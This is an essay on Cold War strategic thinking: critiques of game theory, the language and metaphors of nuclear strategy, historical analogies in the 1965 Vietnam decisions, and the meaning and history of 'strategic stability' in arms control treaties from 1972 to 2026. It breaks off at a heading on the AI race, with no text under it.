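Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist and game theorist, attacked the strategists' reasoning in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). "One cannot play chess if one becomes aware of the pieces as living souls," he wrote, and he thought strategy and conscience were incompatible for the same reason. The critic D. W. Harding set out his argument in The New York Review of Books in 1970.

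Part of the complaint was technical. Before solving a game of this kind, a theorist has to put a number on every outcome, and nobody knows what number to put on a burned city. In the earlier example of chicken, where a collision scored −1,000, driving on was the better choice only if the rival was less than 1 per cent likely to do the same. If we score the collision at −100, the limit rises to 10 per cent, and the mathematics gives no basis for choosing between the two scores.

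Rapoport also accused the strategists of treating the Cold War as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This was unfair to the best of them. Abbey (1991) points out in *Reading Between the Matrices* that Schelling wanted to treat pure conflict as a limiting case and to study situations, such as deterrence, in which rivals also have common interests. In the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled that the book had changed the thinking of an arms control scholar who had always supposed that conflict and common interest could be separated.

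Schelling reviewed *Strategy and Conscience* in an economics journal in 1964. According to Wilson, he took the book to be charging that strategic thinking is bad and that game theory is responsible for it. He rejected both charges and thought the one against game theory weaker, calling it "not a bad guess" but "a wrong one". Forty years later he still denied that security studies owed anything to game theory. In 1961 the game theorist Martin Shubik had similarly found little evidence that Schelling used the theory's formal structure in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Abbey thinks Schelling could not have used it consistently, because he held that rivals often reach agreement through details of context and shared knowledge, which a formal model leaves out.

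According to *The Game Theory Narrative and the Myth of the National Security State* (2009), many Americans of the late 1940s and early 1950s thought of game theory as a way for scientists to prevent a nuclear war by playing the Cold War with rational strategies. Rapoport valued game theory as a source of insight into conflict but did not claim that it could guide policy. He blamed the exaggerated hopes for it on the military profession and "its fringes".

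Schelling's reply leaves one of Rapoport's points unanswered. Rapoport thought game theory was popular because "realism" and "tough-mindedness" had prestige, and that its air of rationality helped make war respectable again. Strategists could benefit from game theory's reputation even if they never solved a game.

The political scientist Philip Green developed this charge in the early 1960s in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*. He argued that a conclusion looks more substantial when somebody seems to have calculated it, although the calculation is only as good as its assumptions. Estimates of the deaths in a "likely" nuclear attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million in Kahn's work, and Green found no principle behind Kahn's choice of figures. He also criticised experiments in which Schelling asked pairs of people to divide $100 in the same way without communicating. They often succeeded,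 and Schelling suggested that enemies might find similarly obvious stopping places in a limited war. But Schelling's subjects shared a culture and had no quarrel. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch induced something like real hostility in his volunteers, he reached the opposite conclusion about the chances of such understandings.

Green concluded that the strategists' analyses were logical descriptions of "policies they have previously chosen to support". If so, Rapoport's remedy would not work, because strategists who gave up game theory would defend the same policies in other terms.

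### Cohn among the defence intellectuals

In the summer of 1984 Carol Cohn attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons with 47 other college teachers, nine of them women. The instructors were "defence intellectuals", civilians who moved between government, universities and research institutes. Cohn then spent a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control as a participant observer, studying the group by joining in its life. She went to lectures, talked with analysts, and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

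Cohn (1987), in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, recorded the vocabulary, including these terms:

| Term | What it referred to |
|---|---|
| Clean bomb | A weapon that releases more of its energy as blast and less as radiation |
| Countervalue attack | The destruction of cities |
| Collateral damage | Human deaths |
| Footprint | The pattern in which one missile's warheads land |
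| Fratricide | The destruction of one warhead by another from the same side |

Analysts also spoke of "surgically clean" strikes on missile silos, though official estimates of the deaths from such strikes ranged from 2 million to 50 million. Some of the language was sexual, such as "deep penetration", and some was domestic. Crews called the missile compartment of a submarine "the Christmas tree farm", and an officer invited visitors to reach through a hole and "pat the missile". Cohn declined to infer the men's motives from this imagery, which came from a wider culture. She liked many of them and wanted to know how the words helped decent people do such work.

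Carol Cohn began by asking the male strategists questions in ordinary English, and they treated her as ignorant or simple. When she switched to their vocabulary, they gave her long, informative answers, but she could no longer express some of her own concerns. Saying "peace" marked a speaker as an activist, and the nearest respectable term was "strategic stability". She enjoyed the jargon, and the more she used it, the less frightened she was of nuclear war. She could talk about the weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

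Cohn came to think that blunter words would not help much, because the models counted weapons and left out people. She quoted a 1985 article on a world in which every missile has one warhead and destroying a silo takes two. If each side has 1,000 missiles, an attacker that fires all of them destroys 500 of the other side's and has none left, so the article concluded that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed." Cohn asked how the attacked country could be better off after a thousand nuclear explosions on its territory.

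A strategist could answer that the calculation was meant to predict whether anybody would attack, and that a correct prediction would help keep people alive. This is a fair defence of its purpose, but the prediction holds only for a government that cares mainly about how many missiles it has left. Cohn goes too far, however, when she describes human beings as absent from the whole subject, because McNamara defined assured destruction partly by the share of the Soviet population that would be killed.

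Cohn's account of her own thinking is good evidence that such a change can happen, but weaker evidence that the language caused it. During the same months she was also learning facts about weapons, making friends with the people who studied them and getting used to a frightening subject, any of which might have calmed her. Other newcomers told her that they soon stopped noticing the language and decided it was not the problem. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, Larkin (2025) describes a similar change in herself, to the point of being impatient with outsiders who recoiled from the jargon. But Larkin had read Cohn as a student in 2016 and knew what to look for, so hers is not an independent case. According to Larkin, it is still not known whether sanitised language makes decision-makers more willing to use nuclear weapons.

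Cohn herself doubted that the language guided decisions. Near the end of the article, she suggests that it works mostly as "an ideological curtain", giving respectable reasons for outcomes that had other causes. This fits the rest of her study, since a vocabulary can change the people who use it without determining which missiles a government buys. But it means her article is better evidence for a claim about how analysts think than for one about policy.

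### States as persons, security as a container

Cohn studied a small profession, but the linguist George Lakoff thought that everybody reasons through metaphors, mostly without noticing. He and the philosopher Mark Johnson set out this view, known as conceptual metaphor theory, in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). On their account, a metaphor maps a familiar source domain on to a less familiar target domain. People who speak of "attacking" a claim or "defending" a position are mapping war on to argument, and they carry over inferences as well as words, such as the idea that an argument has a winner.

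Lakoff's essay *Metaphor and War*, which circulated by email around the start of the Gulf War in January 1991, begins "Metaphors can kill." Its central example is the metaphor of the state as a person, with neighbours, a home and a character. Schelling's householder and burglar, and Russell's two drivers, depend on the same metaphor. The metaphor makes a state's interests look like one person's, which hides who inside the country gains from a war and who dies in it.

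When people think of states as persons, they can tell a war as a fairy tale with a villain, a victim and a hero. Lakoff found two versions in the American case for war. In one, Iraq threatened the United States by endangering its oil supply, and the hero acted in self-defence. In the other, Iraq had raped Kuwait, and the hero came to the rescue. He thought the administration settled on the rescue story because the public would not accept trading lives for oil. But American troops were already in Saudi Arabia while officials were still looking for a story that worked, which counts against the idea that either story produced the policy. Lakoff could reply that both stories rested on the metaphor of the state as a person, which nobody had chosen.

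Paul Chilton, a linguist who applied the theory to the Cold War, argued in *Security Metaphors* (1996) that ideas of security depend heavily on the image of a container, with an inside, an outside and a boundary. Kennan's "containment" combined this image with that of a fluid. Policy-makers who think this way tend to see safety as defending the boundary, and may overlook the trade, migration and alliances that cross it.

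Chilton also followed Mikhail Gorbachev's phrase "common European house" from Russian into other languages. The Russian word *dom* readily suggests a block of flats, where each family has its own front door. Many western Europeans pictured a family house instead, and replied that its occupants should be able to walk freely from room to room. Both sides thought they were using the same metaphor. The replies give Chilton strong evidence of what people inferred from it, but a text cannot show what its author would have done without the metaphor.

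### Khong and the Vietnam decisions of 1965

In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied how American decision-makers used historical analogies in choosing to fight in Vietnam. He argued that an analogy helps a decision-maker perform six tasks, and he considered the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 the most influential analogy in 1965.

| Task | What officials could take from Korea |
|---|---|
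| Define the situation | A communist north was attacking a non-communist south |
| Judge the stakes | Defeat would encourage aggression elsewhere |
| Find a course of action | Send American forces |
| Estimate its chance of success | Good, since South Korea had survived |
| Judge whether it is right | It is right to help the victim of an attack |
| Notice its dangers | China might intervene, as it did in 1950 |

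Khong first asked which options each analogy was consistent with. On 27 July 1965 President Johnson put five options to his advisers: overwhelming bombing, withdrawal, holding on with the forces already there, a war footing with the reserves called up, and giving the commanders the men they needed without a dramatic mobilisation. He chose the last, and the next day announced an increase from 75,000 troops to 125,000. The analogy with the Munich conference of 1938 supports fighting but offers little guidance on how hard, while the analogy with France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 supports leaving. The Korean analogy fits Johnson's choice more closely, because it supports fighting but avoiding anything that might bring in China. Khong explained the gradual start of the bombing campaign earlier that year the same way.

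Khong then searched memoranda, notes of meetings and interviews for signs that officials had actually reasoned like this. The obvious objection is that leaders choose an analogy to justify what they have already decided. Khong answered that officials used analogies in private as well as in speeches. This shows that the analogies weren't only for the public, but they could still have been justifications, because an official in a closed meeting is often trying to win over the president.

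In October 1964 George Ball, the under-secretary of state, challenged the comparison between Korea and Vietnam in a long memorandum on their differences, which Mary Hesse would have called the negative analogy. In Korea, he noted, the United States had a United Nations mandate and the support of many other countries. South Korea had a stable government and troops willing to fight, and the war had begun with an open invasion. Ball's colleagues went on citing Korea. Khong pointed to psychological research in which people held on to a belief after its basis had been discredited. But people who had chosen the Korean comparison because it supported their policy would have done the same.

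The officials' careers are better evidence for Khong's argument. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had handled Korea at the State Department in 1950, while Ball had worked for the French government as a lawyer. Both had acquired their analogies long before they had to choose a policy for 1965. But their experience could also have affected their judgement in other ways, for instance by making Rusk more worried about China. Congressional politics, as well as the Korean analogy, favoured Johnson's choice, because a mobilisation would have endangered his domestic programme.

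### Experiments on beasts and viruses

Experimenters, unlike historians, can randomly assign different comparisons to similar people. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave students in a political science class a description of an imaginary international crisis. Some versions contained incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees in boxcars, while others contained reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. Students who read the Second World War versions recommended more forceful intervention, although they did not rate the crisis as more like that war than the other students did. They seem to have been influenced by a resemblance they had not consciously judged important.

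*Metaphors We Think With* (2011), by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, reports five experiments on how metaphors affect people's views about crime, with nearly 1,500 participants. Participants read about rising crime in a fictional city, with the same statistics but with crime described either as a beast preying on the city or as a virus infecting it. In the first experiment, about three-quarters of those who read about a beast proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The virus group more often suggested social reform. When asked what had influenced them, hardly anybody mentioned the metaphor. It had no detectable effect when it came at the end of the passage, which suggests that it worked by affecting how people took in the facts.

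Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers did not find the effect in four follow-up experiments published in 2014. They added a version of the text with no metaphor, and in two experiments they also asked about people's preferences before they read it. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies, so the old list of policies no longer separated the two groups well. With new materials they found an effect again. Their explanation may be right, but an effect that depends on the year and the list of answers is a poor basis for predicting how a metaphor will influence cabinet decisions.

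In 2017 Amber Boeynaems and colleagues reviewed 109 studies of metaphor in politics. Scholars who analysed texts typically reported strong effects on opinion, while experiments that measured people's responses gave mixed results. This is a reason to be cautious about Lakoff and Chilton, who could show which inferences a metaphor could prompt but did not measure how many people drew them.

### Cause and justification

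The experiments can establish causes because readers are randomly assigned a version. Their participants, however, spent a few minutes on a problem they were not responsible for solving and heard nobody argue the other side. The officials Khong studied had months, expert staff and rivals who attacked their comparisons, but nobody can test what the president would have decided in 1965 if he had not known about Korea. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it plausible that analogies affected the Vietnam decisions, but do not show by how much.

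If Wilson is right that strategists attached "stability" to policies they had already chosen, the word cannot explain why they first wanted those policies. It may still help to explain why the policies survived. Governments need votes and money, and a justification can help win both even if the person offering it never needed persuading. The Senate authorised the Gulf War by 52 votes to 47, so a story that persuaded three senators to vote yes would have mattered, whatever President Bush's own reasons were.

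Ball came close to testing whether a different analogy would change the policy. In the summer of 1965 he pressed his colleagues to compare Vietnam to France's war in Indochina instead of to Korea. McGeorge Bundy answered with a memorandum on whether the French analogy was useful. He wrote that France had been fighting an unpopular colonial war with a divided public at home, and that the United States was not. The officials considered the rival comparison point by point and recommended the same policy as before.

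## Strategic stability in treaties and in dispute, 1972 to 2026

The stability model's effect on decisions is easier to trace than that of historical analogies, because American and Soviet negotiators turned the model into limits on particular weapons. The two governments signed the first two agreements in Moscow in May 1972, and the last remaining one expired in February 2026. Throughout that period, supporters of strategic stability disagreed about what the term meant, and some historians now doubt that either government wanted it.

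### One warhead or ten

In the late 1960s American engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. Strategists call these warheads multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. They seem to add firepower cheaply, but they also change the reward for striking first.

Suppose that each side has 100 missiles in silos, and that one warhead destroys a silo with probability 0.8.

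| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads fired at each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Missiles the attacker spends | 100 | 20 |
| Missiles the defender has left | 20 | 4 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 80 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker fires its whole force and still faces 20 missiles, whereas with ten warheads per missile it uses a fifth of its force and destroys 96 per cent of the other side's. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, call this a double advantage, because each attacking missile can hit several silos and each silo it hits may hold several warheads. *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, likewise says that MIRVs increased both the capability and the incentive to strike first.

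The table counts only missiles, but the four that survive in the second column carry 40 warheads, twice as many as the 20 single-warhead missiles that survive in the first. A government that cares mainly about its own cities would therefore find the second attack no more attractive. But an attacker with ten warheads per missile can send four to each silo, using 40 missiles, and have about an 85 per cent chance of destroying every missile, whereas an attacker with single-warhead missiles has only enough to send one to each silo.

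The argument also depends on where the missiles are based. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, objected that critics of MIRVs drew conclusions about deterrence without distinguishing missiles in silos from missiles in submarines. An enemy cannot target a submarine it cannot find, however many warheads the submarine carries, and the extra warheads make retaliation more certain. MIRVs on submarines threaten stability only if they are accurate enough to destroy silos.

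Bunn and Tsipis doubted the probabilities. They estimated that a good Soviet warhead had a 63 per cent chance of destroying an American silo if it worked perfectly, and that two had an 86 per cent chance, so 2,000 warheads would destroy nearly 90 per cent of the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles. But if only three missiles in four worked properly, the chance for two warheads fell to 72 per cent. Random misses would average out over 2,000 warheads, but an unexpected wind or a faulty map of the earth's gravity could shift every warhead aimed at one missile field. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not be confident of destroying much more than half of the silos. In the ten-warhead example, the surviving half would still hold 500 warheads.

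### Missile defences and the treaty of 1972

Suppose each side in the ten-warhead example also has a defence that can stop 40 warheads. If a side waits and its enemy strikes first with all 1,000 warheads, 960 get through. If it strikes first, with two warheads for each silo, the enemy has only 40 warheads left and the defence can stop them all. A weak defence could therefore be far more useful to a side that attacks first. Real defences would probably do worse, but the other side's planners could not count on that.

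McNamara spoke to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about this subject over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. A caption at the National Security Archive describes Kosygin as bemused. By the time formal talks began in 1969, the accepted standard was that both sides should have what McNamara had called assured destruction, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability*.

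The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 26 May 1972 put that standard into law without using the word "stability". It forbade each country to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles. According to the official summary in FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each side thus "leaves unchallenged the penetration capability" of the other's retaliatory force. Each could defend its capital and one field of missile silos, at least 1,300 kilometres apart, with no more than 100 interceptors at either place. A later protocol reduced the two sites to one. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outwards, so that they could not help defend the interior.

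The permission to defend a missile field follows from the model, because interceptors around silos help a retaliatory force survive, while those around cities reduce the damage the other side could do in retaliation.

The preamble also predicted that limits on defences would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". This was McNamara's action-reaction argument, and events soon gave reason to doubt it.

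### What SALT left out

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced both the treaty and a five-year freeze on launchers for offensive missiles. Under the *Interim Agreement* (FAS, 1972), neither side could start building new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles, and a protocol allowed the United States up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950. Both could modernise their missiles, and the agreement set no limit on warheads.

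A government could therefore replace every single-warhead missile with one that carried ten, moving from the first column of the table to the second, without breaking the agreement. The encyclopaedia entry *SALT Treaties* attributes the gap partly to timing. The talks opened about a year late, and in that year the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, so it had little reason to give up its new lead.

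The difficulty of inspection was another obstacle. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. American negotiators also proposed banning intercontinental missiles on mobile land launchers. They dropped the proposal, but declared that deploying such missiles would be inconsistent with the aims of the agreement. By the model's logic, mobile missiles are among the better weapons to have because an attacker cannot easily find them, but inspectors cannot easily find them either.

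SALT II, which Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, did address MIRVs. The treaty's outline, as given in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, allowed each side 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which as many as 1,320 could carry MIRVs. In January 1980, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and the Senate never approved the treaty.

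By 1983 this arithmetic was a real worry in Washington. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, reported that the Soviet Union had more than 5,000 warheads on nearly 1,400 intercontinental missiles, while the United States had about 2,150 on 1,047. The Soviet Union could aim two warheads at each American silo using 2,094 warheads, well under half of its total. The United States had too few warheads on its land-based missiles to do the same, but it had about 5,000 more in submarines, which the Soviet Union could not reliably find.

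The commission wrote that stability should be "the primary objective" of both arms control and new weapons. It wanted fewer warheads in each silo, so that each silo would be a less valuable target. But it also wanted missiles that could destroy Soviet silos, and those would give Soviet leaders a reason to fire early in a crisis. The commission defended this by arguing that a one-sided ability to destroy such targets would be "extremely unstable over the long run". Here "stability" again means something like an even balance between the two sides' forces.

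Gavin argues that the 1972 agreements shifted the arms competition toward the quality of weapons. The United States invested in the MX missile, the Trident D-5 submarine missile, the Pershing II and the B-1 bomber. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a medium-range missile aimed at western Europe. Because the SS-20 was mobile and hard to destroy, Soviet officials could point out that it met criteria the Americans had suggested during the talks. It still frightened West Germany and helped bring on the last great crisis of the Cold War.

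The preamble's prediction thus looks poor, though supporters of the treaty can reply that without it both sides might have built nationwide defences and then added still more warheads to get through them. Nobody can test this. Gavin suggests that Washington might have done better to let Moscow waste money on Galosh, the missile defence around its capital, which few American experts expected to work. This assumes that American planners would have ignored a large Soviet defence, which is unlikely because they bought weapons for the worst plausible case.

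### From the joint statement to START II

On 1 June 1990 the Soviet and US governments jointly adopted the language of stability. The *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990) commits them to three aims, all of which can be read from the table: "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike", putting fewer warheads on each missile or bomber, and favouring weapons that are likely to survive an attack.

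The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, applied them. Its main ceilings for each side appear in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Message to the Senate* (1991):

| What the treaty limited | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 |
| Warheads counted under the treaty's rules | 6,000 |
| Of these, warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 |
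| Of these, warheads on mobile land-based missiles | 1,100 |
| Warheads on heavy land-based missiles | 1,540, on 154 missiles |

Only the Soviet Union had heavy missiles. Each carried ten warheads, as in the second column of the earlier table, and President Bush called them "the most destabilizing weapons in existence". The treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy at least 22 heavy-missile launchers a year for seven years, which would halve the force. It treated bombers leniently because they take hours to arrive and are poor weapons for a surprise attack. It also provided for twelve kinds of on-site inspection, which had been out of the question in 1972, so negotiators no longer had to rely on counting silos from space.

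START II went further. Bush (1993), in *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Russia-United States Treaty*, explained that it would ban MIRVs on land-based missiles and cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads. Both countries' silo-based missiles would again have carried only one warhead each.

The treaty also let each side keep up to 1,750 warheads on submarines, which Bush called "a stabilizing sea-based force". Submarines were the strongest part of the American force and land-based missiles the strongest part of the Russian one, so the rule favoured the United States. Submarines give an enemy no incentive to strike first, which is a sound reason to favour them. But the Trident D-5 was accurate enough to attack silos, so American submarines could now be used in a first strike as well as in retaliation. The same weapon can be both stabilising and destabilising, and governments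 tend to mention whichever effect supports their case.

START II never came into force. In the *Joint Statement Between the United States and the Russian Federation* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 1999), the two governments still recognised the "fundamental importance" of the ABM Treaty for further reductions. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and within days workers broke ground on a missile-defence site in Alaska. Russia declared on 14 June that START II no longer bound it. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads but did not revive START II's ban on land-based MIRVs.

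### Three definitions and a fourth

The Obama administration, which negotiated New START, put strategic stability at the centre of its nuclear relations with Russia and China, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Strategic Stability* (2013). The administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy used "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times (Acton 2013, *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*) and defined none of them. Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, found that the idea's supporters had "never actually been able to coalesce around a single definition".

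Edward Warner, an American official who had worked on New START, identified three common senses of strategic stability. In the narrowest, neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build more of them (arms-race stability). A broader sense is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers. The broadest is a world or region in which states live in harmony.

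The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how much these definitions differ. India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan for several days, so the relationship was unstable in the second sense, and it had not been harmonious for decades. But if neither government had an incentive to use a nuclear weapon, it was still stable in a crisis. If the Indian army had broken through and Pakistan had used a nuclear weapon to stop it, that would have been instability in Warner's narrowest sense, but not by Acton's own definition, because Pakistan would have been responding to a conventional attack.

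Acton calls a relationship stable if neither side has reason to change its nuclear forces or their readiness "out of concern that an adversary might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis". He argues that crisis instability and arms-race instability are the same reaction at different speeds. A government that fears for its weapons can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build more over several years. In October 1969 the Chinese defence minister, Lin Biao, ordered an alert because he feared a Soviet nuclear attack. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that the Americans had studied a first strike against the Soviet Union.

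Acton's practical reason for keeping the definition narrow is that remedies for one danger may worsen another. Some American strategists want to be able to destroy a small nuclear power's whole arsenal, so that its leader cannot use a few weapons to escape defeat in a conventional war. But that ability might persuade the leader to fire before losing the arsenal. If "stability" covers both dangers, one person can call the policy stabilising and another call it destabilising without discovering what they disagree about.

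Broad definitions also raise a political difficulty. Stability in a wide sense favours whoever is content with the present order, as Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, observes in *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, published by New Paradigms Forum. A state that wants to change that order has no reason to value such stability. *USIP's Clarion Call on Strategic Stability*, also from New Paradigms Forum, nevertheless welcomes a wider definition because more than the nuclear balance keeps rivals out of a major war. This is true, but Acton can accept it and still want a separate word for the nuclear part.

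Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, objects even to the narrow sense. He called the pursuit of strategic stability the most serious obstacle to nuclear disarmament, because almost everybody supports it, including people who want to abolish the weapons (Podvig 2012). Opponents of deep cuts can use Schelling's argument that two large forces can be safer than two small ones to claim that the cuts would be destabilising, and they will sometimes be right.

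### Moscow and Beijing

Soviet planners began from a different model than the Americans did. Acton reports that their war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on striking before an American attack could land, and that they added options for retaliation only from the early 1970s. The historian David Yost has collected much evidence that Soviet leaders never accepted mutual vulnerability as a goal. They kept adding weapons after their force could survive a first strike, which surprised Americans who had expected them to stop.

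Russian officials now use the phrase "strategic stability" often and loosely. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has said that Russia will not agree to further cuts until the two sides address everything that affects strategic stability. His list includes missile defences and accurate non-nuclear weapons, both of which could threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. It also includes imbalances in conventional forces, which suggests a much broader meaning. Russian writers have a related term, "strategic deterrence", which is wider than the Western idea of deterrence. Zatsepina (2026) explains in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that it covers military and non-military measures in peace and war. Unsurprisingly, then, a decade of American-Russian talks on strategic stability failed to settle even what the talks should be about, as McDowell (2025) complains in *Stability by Any Other Name*.

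Many Chinese writers regard balance and symmetry as part of strategic stability. On that view, the concept does not fit relations between China and the United States, because American power is so much greater. The American model deliberately left out balance and symmetry, so in the bomber and submarine examples at the beginning, forces could be equal and unstable or unequal and stable. Perkovich argues in *Engaging China* that the two governments must recognise that each can annihilate the other before they can agree on a definition to guide what they build.

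Yost thought that the Soviet Union's rejection of the model undermined American policy. Acton answers that reassurance matters most when a rival plans to strike first. If Soviet leaders expected to fire as soon as an American attack seemed certain, they needed to believe that Washington had nothing to gain by attacking. The United States could encourage that belief without Soviet agreement, by putting missiles in submarines and not threatening Soviet retaliatory forces. It consistently put missiles in submarines but made almost no effort to avoid threatening those forces.

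### Did nuclear weapons transform politics?

In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis argued that mutual vulnerability had fundamentally changed relations between great powers. If each side can destroy the other whatever happens on the battlefield, neither can win a major war. He expected peace between them, few serious crises and only a weak link between the size of a state's arsenal and its success in disputes. Like Brodie, he saw little value in further weapons once retaliation was assured.

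Two books published in 2020 start from the fact that governments kept seeking an advantage. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that a second-strike force is harder to build and keep than Jervis supposed. Hidden missiles may become vulnerable as a rival's sensors and accuracy improve, so competition can be a sensible precaution. In *The Revolution That Failed*, Brendan Green argues that American leaders of the 1970s thought the nuclear balance could change. They used arms control partly to shift the competition from numbers, where the Soviet Union did well, to technology, where the United States did better.

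The record of the 1970s supports these authors. According to Gavin, declassified papers show that Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the main principles of the stability argument, although he signed the treaty that best expresses it. The weapons the United States bought after 1972 were better suited to destroying Soviet forces than to punishing Soviet cities.

Jervis knew that American policy did not follow his logic, and he had criticised it for years for that reason. His defenders can therefore argue that governments wasted their money on a competition that never gave anyone a usable advantage. Their favourite example is the Cuban crisis of 1962, when the United States had a large nuclear lead. Six of Kennedy's senior advisers wrote twenty years later that this lead had not been a critical factor. However, Soviet inferiority was one reason Khrushchev sent the missiles.

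The two sides are partly answering different questions. Lieber, Press and Green better explain why states kept arming, which Jervis has to attribute to error or domestic politics. It is much harder to settle whether an advantage in weapons would have been worth having in a war, since no leader has tried to use one. Even a president who thought a first strike would probably destroy every Soviet missile would have had to consider that a few might survive.

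### Stability against coercion and alliances

Gavin's criticism concerns what the United States wanted nuclear weapons to do. Schelling wanted both to reduce the risk of nuclear war and to exploit it, as Jervis noted in 1993. He wrote about reassuring an adversary who might attack out of fear when he discussed arms control, but about showing an adversary that one would not back down when he discussed deterrence. Trachtenberg found the same tension in nearly all the leading strategists of the period.

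Alliances made the problem worse, because the United States had promised to defend West Germany against a stronger Soviet army, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Suppose that Washington rates the harm from losing West Germany at 10 and the harm from Soviet retaliation at 1,000. Resisting is then worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear war is no more than 1 per cent. If an American first strike could reduce the harm from retaliation to 50, Washington could accept a risk of 20 per cent, and its promise would be far more believable. But Soviet forces would then be vulnerable, which is destabilizing according to the stability model.

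West German leaders who doubted the promise might have wanted nuclear weapons of their own, and Moscow might have gone to war to stop them. Gavin concludes that stability between the superpowers made it harder to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. In his account, a political bargain eased the confrontation over Berlin. By 1963 Washington had in effect committed to keeping West Germany non-nuclear, and Moscow stopped pressing its demands on the city. The United States still had a large nuclear lead at the time. The détente of the 1970s broke down after the two sides' nuclear forces had become roughly equal.

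This history shows that secure forces do not necessarily produce good relations. Acton replies that serious advocates of stability never claimed they would, only that if relations broke down for some other reason, nobody should feel forced to fire first. He accepts that stability may conflict with deterring attacks on allies, and treats it as one test of nuclear policy among several. On that reading, he and Gavin disagree mainly about how much weight the test deserves. Gavin has shown that American governments gave it less weight than their public language suggested, but not that this made them safer.

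### Three large nuclear powers

New START expired in February 2026 and nothing replaced it. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up as key reasons. In January 2025 President Trump announced a large expansion of missile defences, later called Golden Dome. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that the United States would develop limited nuclear options that "advantage us" and offer a chance of controlling escalation. Colby had co-edited the 2013 book in which Acton's chapter appeared.

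China still has far fewer warheads than either the United States or Russia, but it is adding them quickly. Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt the old model of arms control to three nuclear "peers". Part of the difficulty is that START rested on equality between two countries, and three countries cannot each have as many warheads as the other two combined unless all three have none.

A third power also changes what it takes to survive an attack. Suppose all the powers have equal numbers of single-warhead missiles in silos, a warhead destroys a silo with probability 0.8, as before, and 50 surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack.

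| | Warheads available per silo | Share of silos that survive | Silos each power needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two powers | 1 | 20% | 250 |
| Three powers, if two attack together | 2 | 4% | 1,250 |

The world total rises from 500 missiles to 3,750, although no state has become more aggressive. If the attackers do not combine, the third power instead gives a state a new reason to hold back, because firing all 250 of its missiles at one rival would leave it none to deter the other. The result depends on who might side with whom, an old question in balance-of-power thinking that the two-sided model could ignore.

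Missiles that nobody can find largely avoid this problem. The same fifty missiles at sea can deter two rivals as well as one. But if a government also wants to be able to destroy both rivals' forces, it needs enough weapons for both, and each rival again faces a force built to fight two.

Missile defences cause trouble among three powers in a similar way. If an American attack would leave Russia with 500 warheads and China with 100, a defence that could stop 100 would hardly matter to Russia but would leave China unable to retaliate. The United States could truthfully tell Russia that the system did not threaten it, and the system would still give China a reason to build more weapons.

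The two governments faced a small version of the problem in 1972. The Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, pointed out that America's NATO allies also had missile submarines. He declared that if those allies built more than they already had or were building, the Soviet Union would be entitled to add to its own. The Americans rejected the claim, and rejected it again after he repeated it on the day of signing. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal to help protect other European states.

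## The "AI race" and the comparison with nuclear weapons

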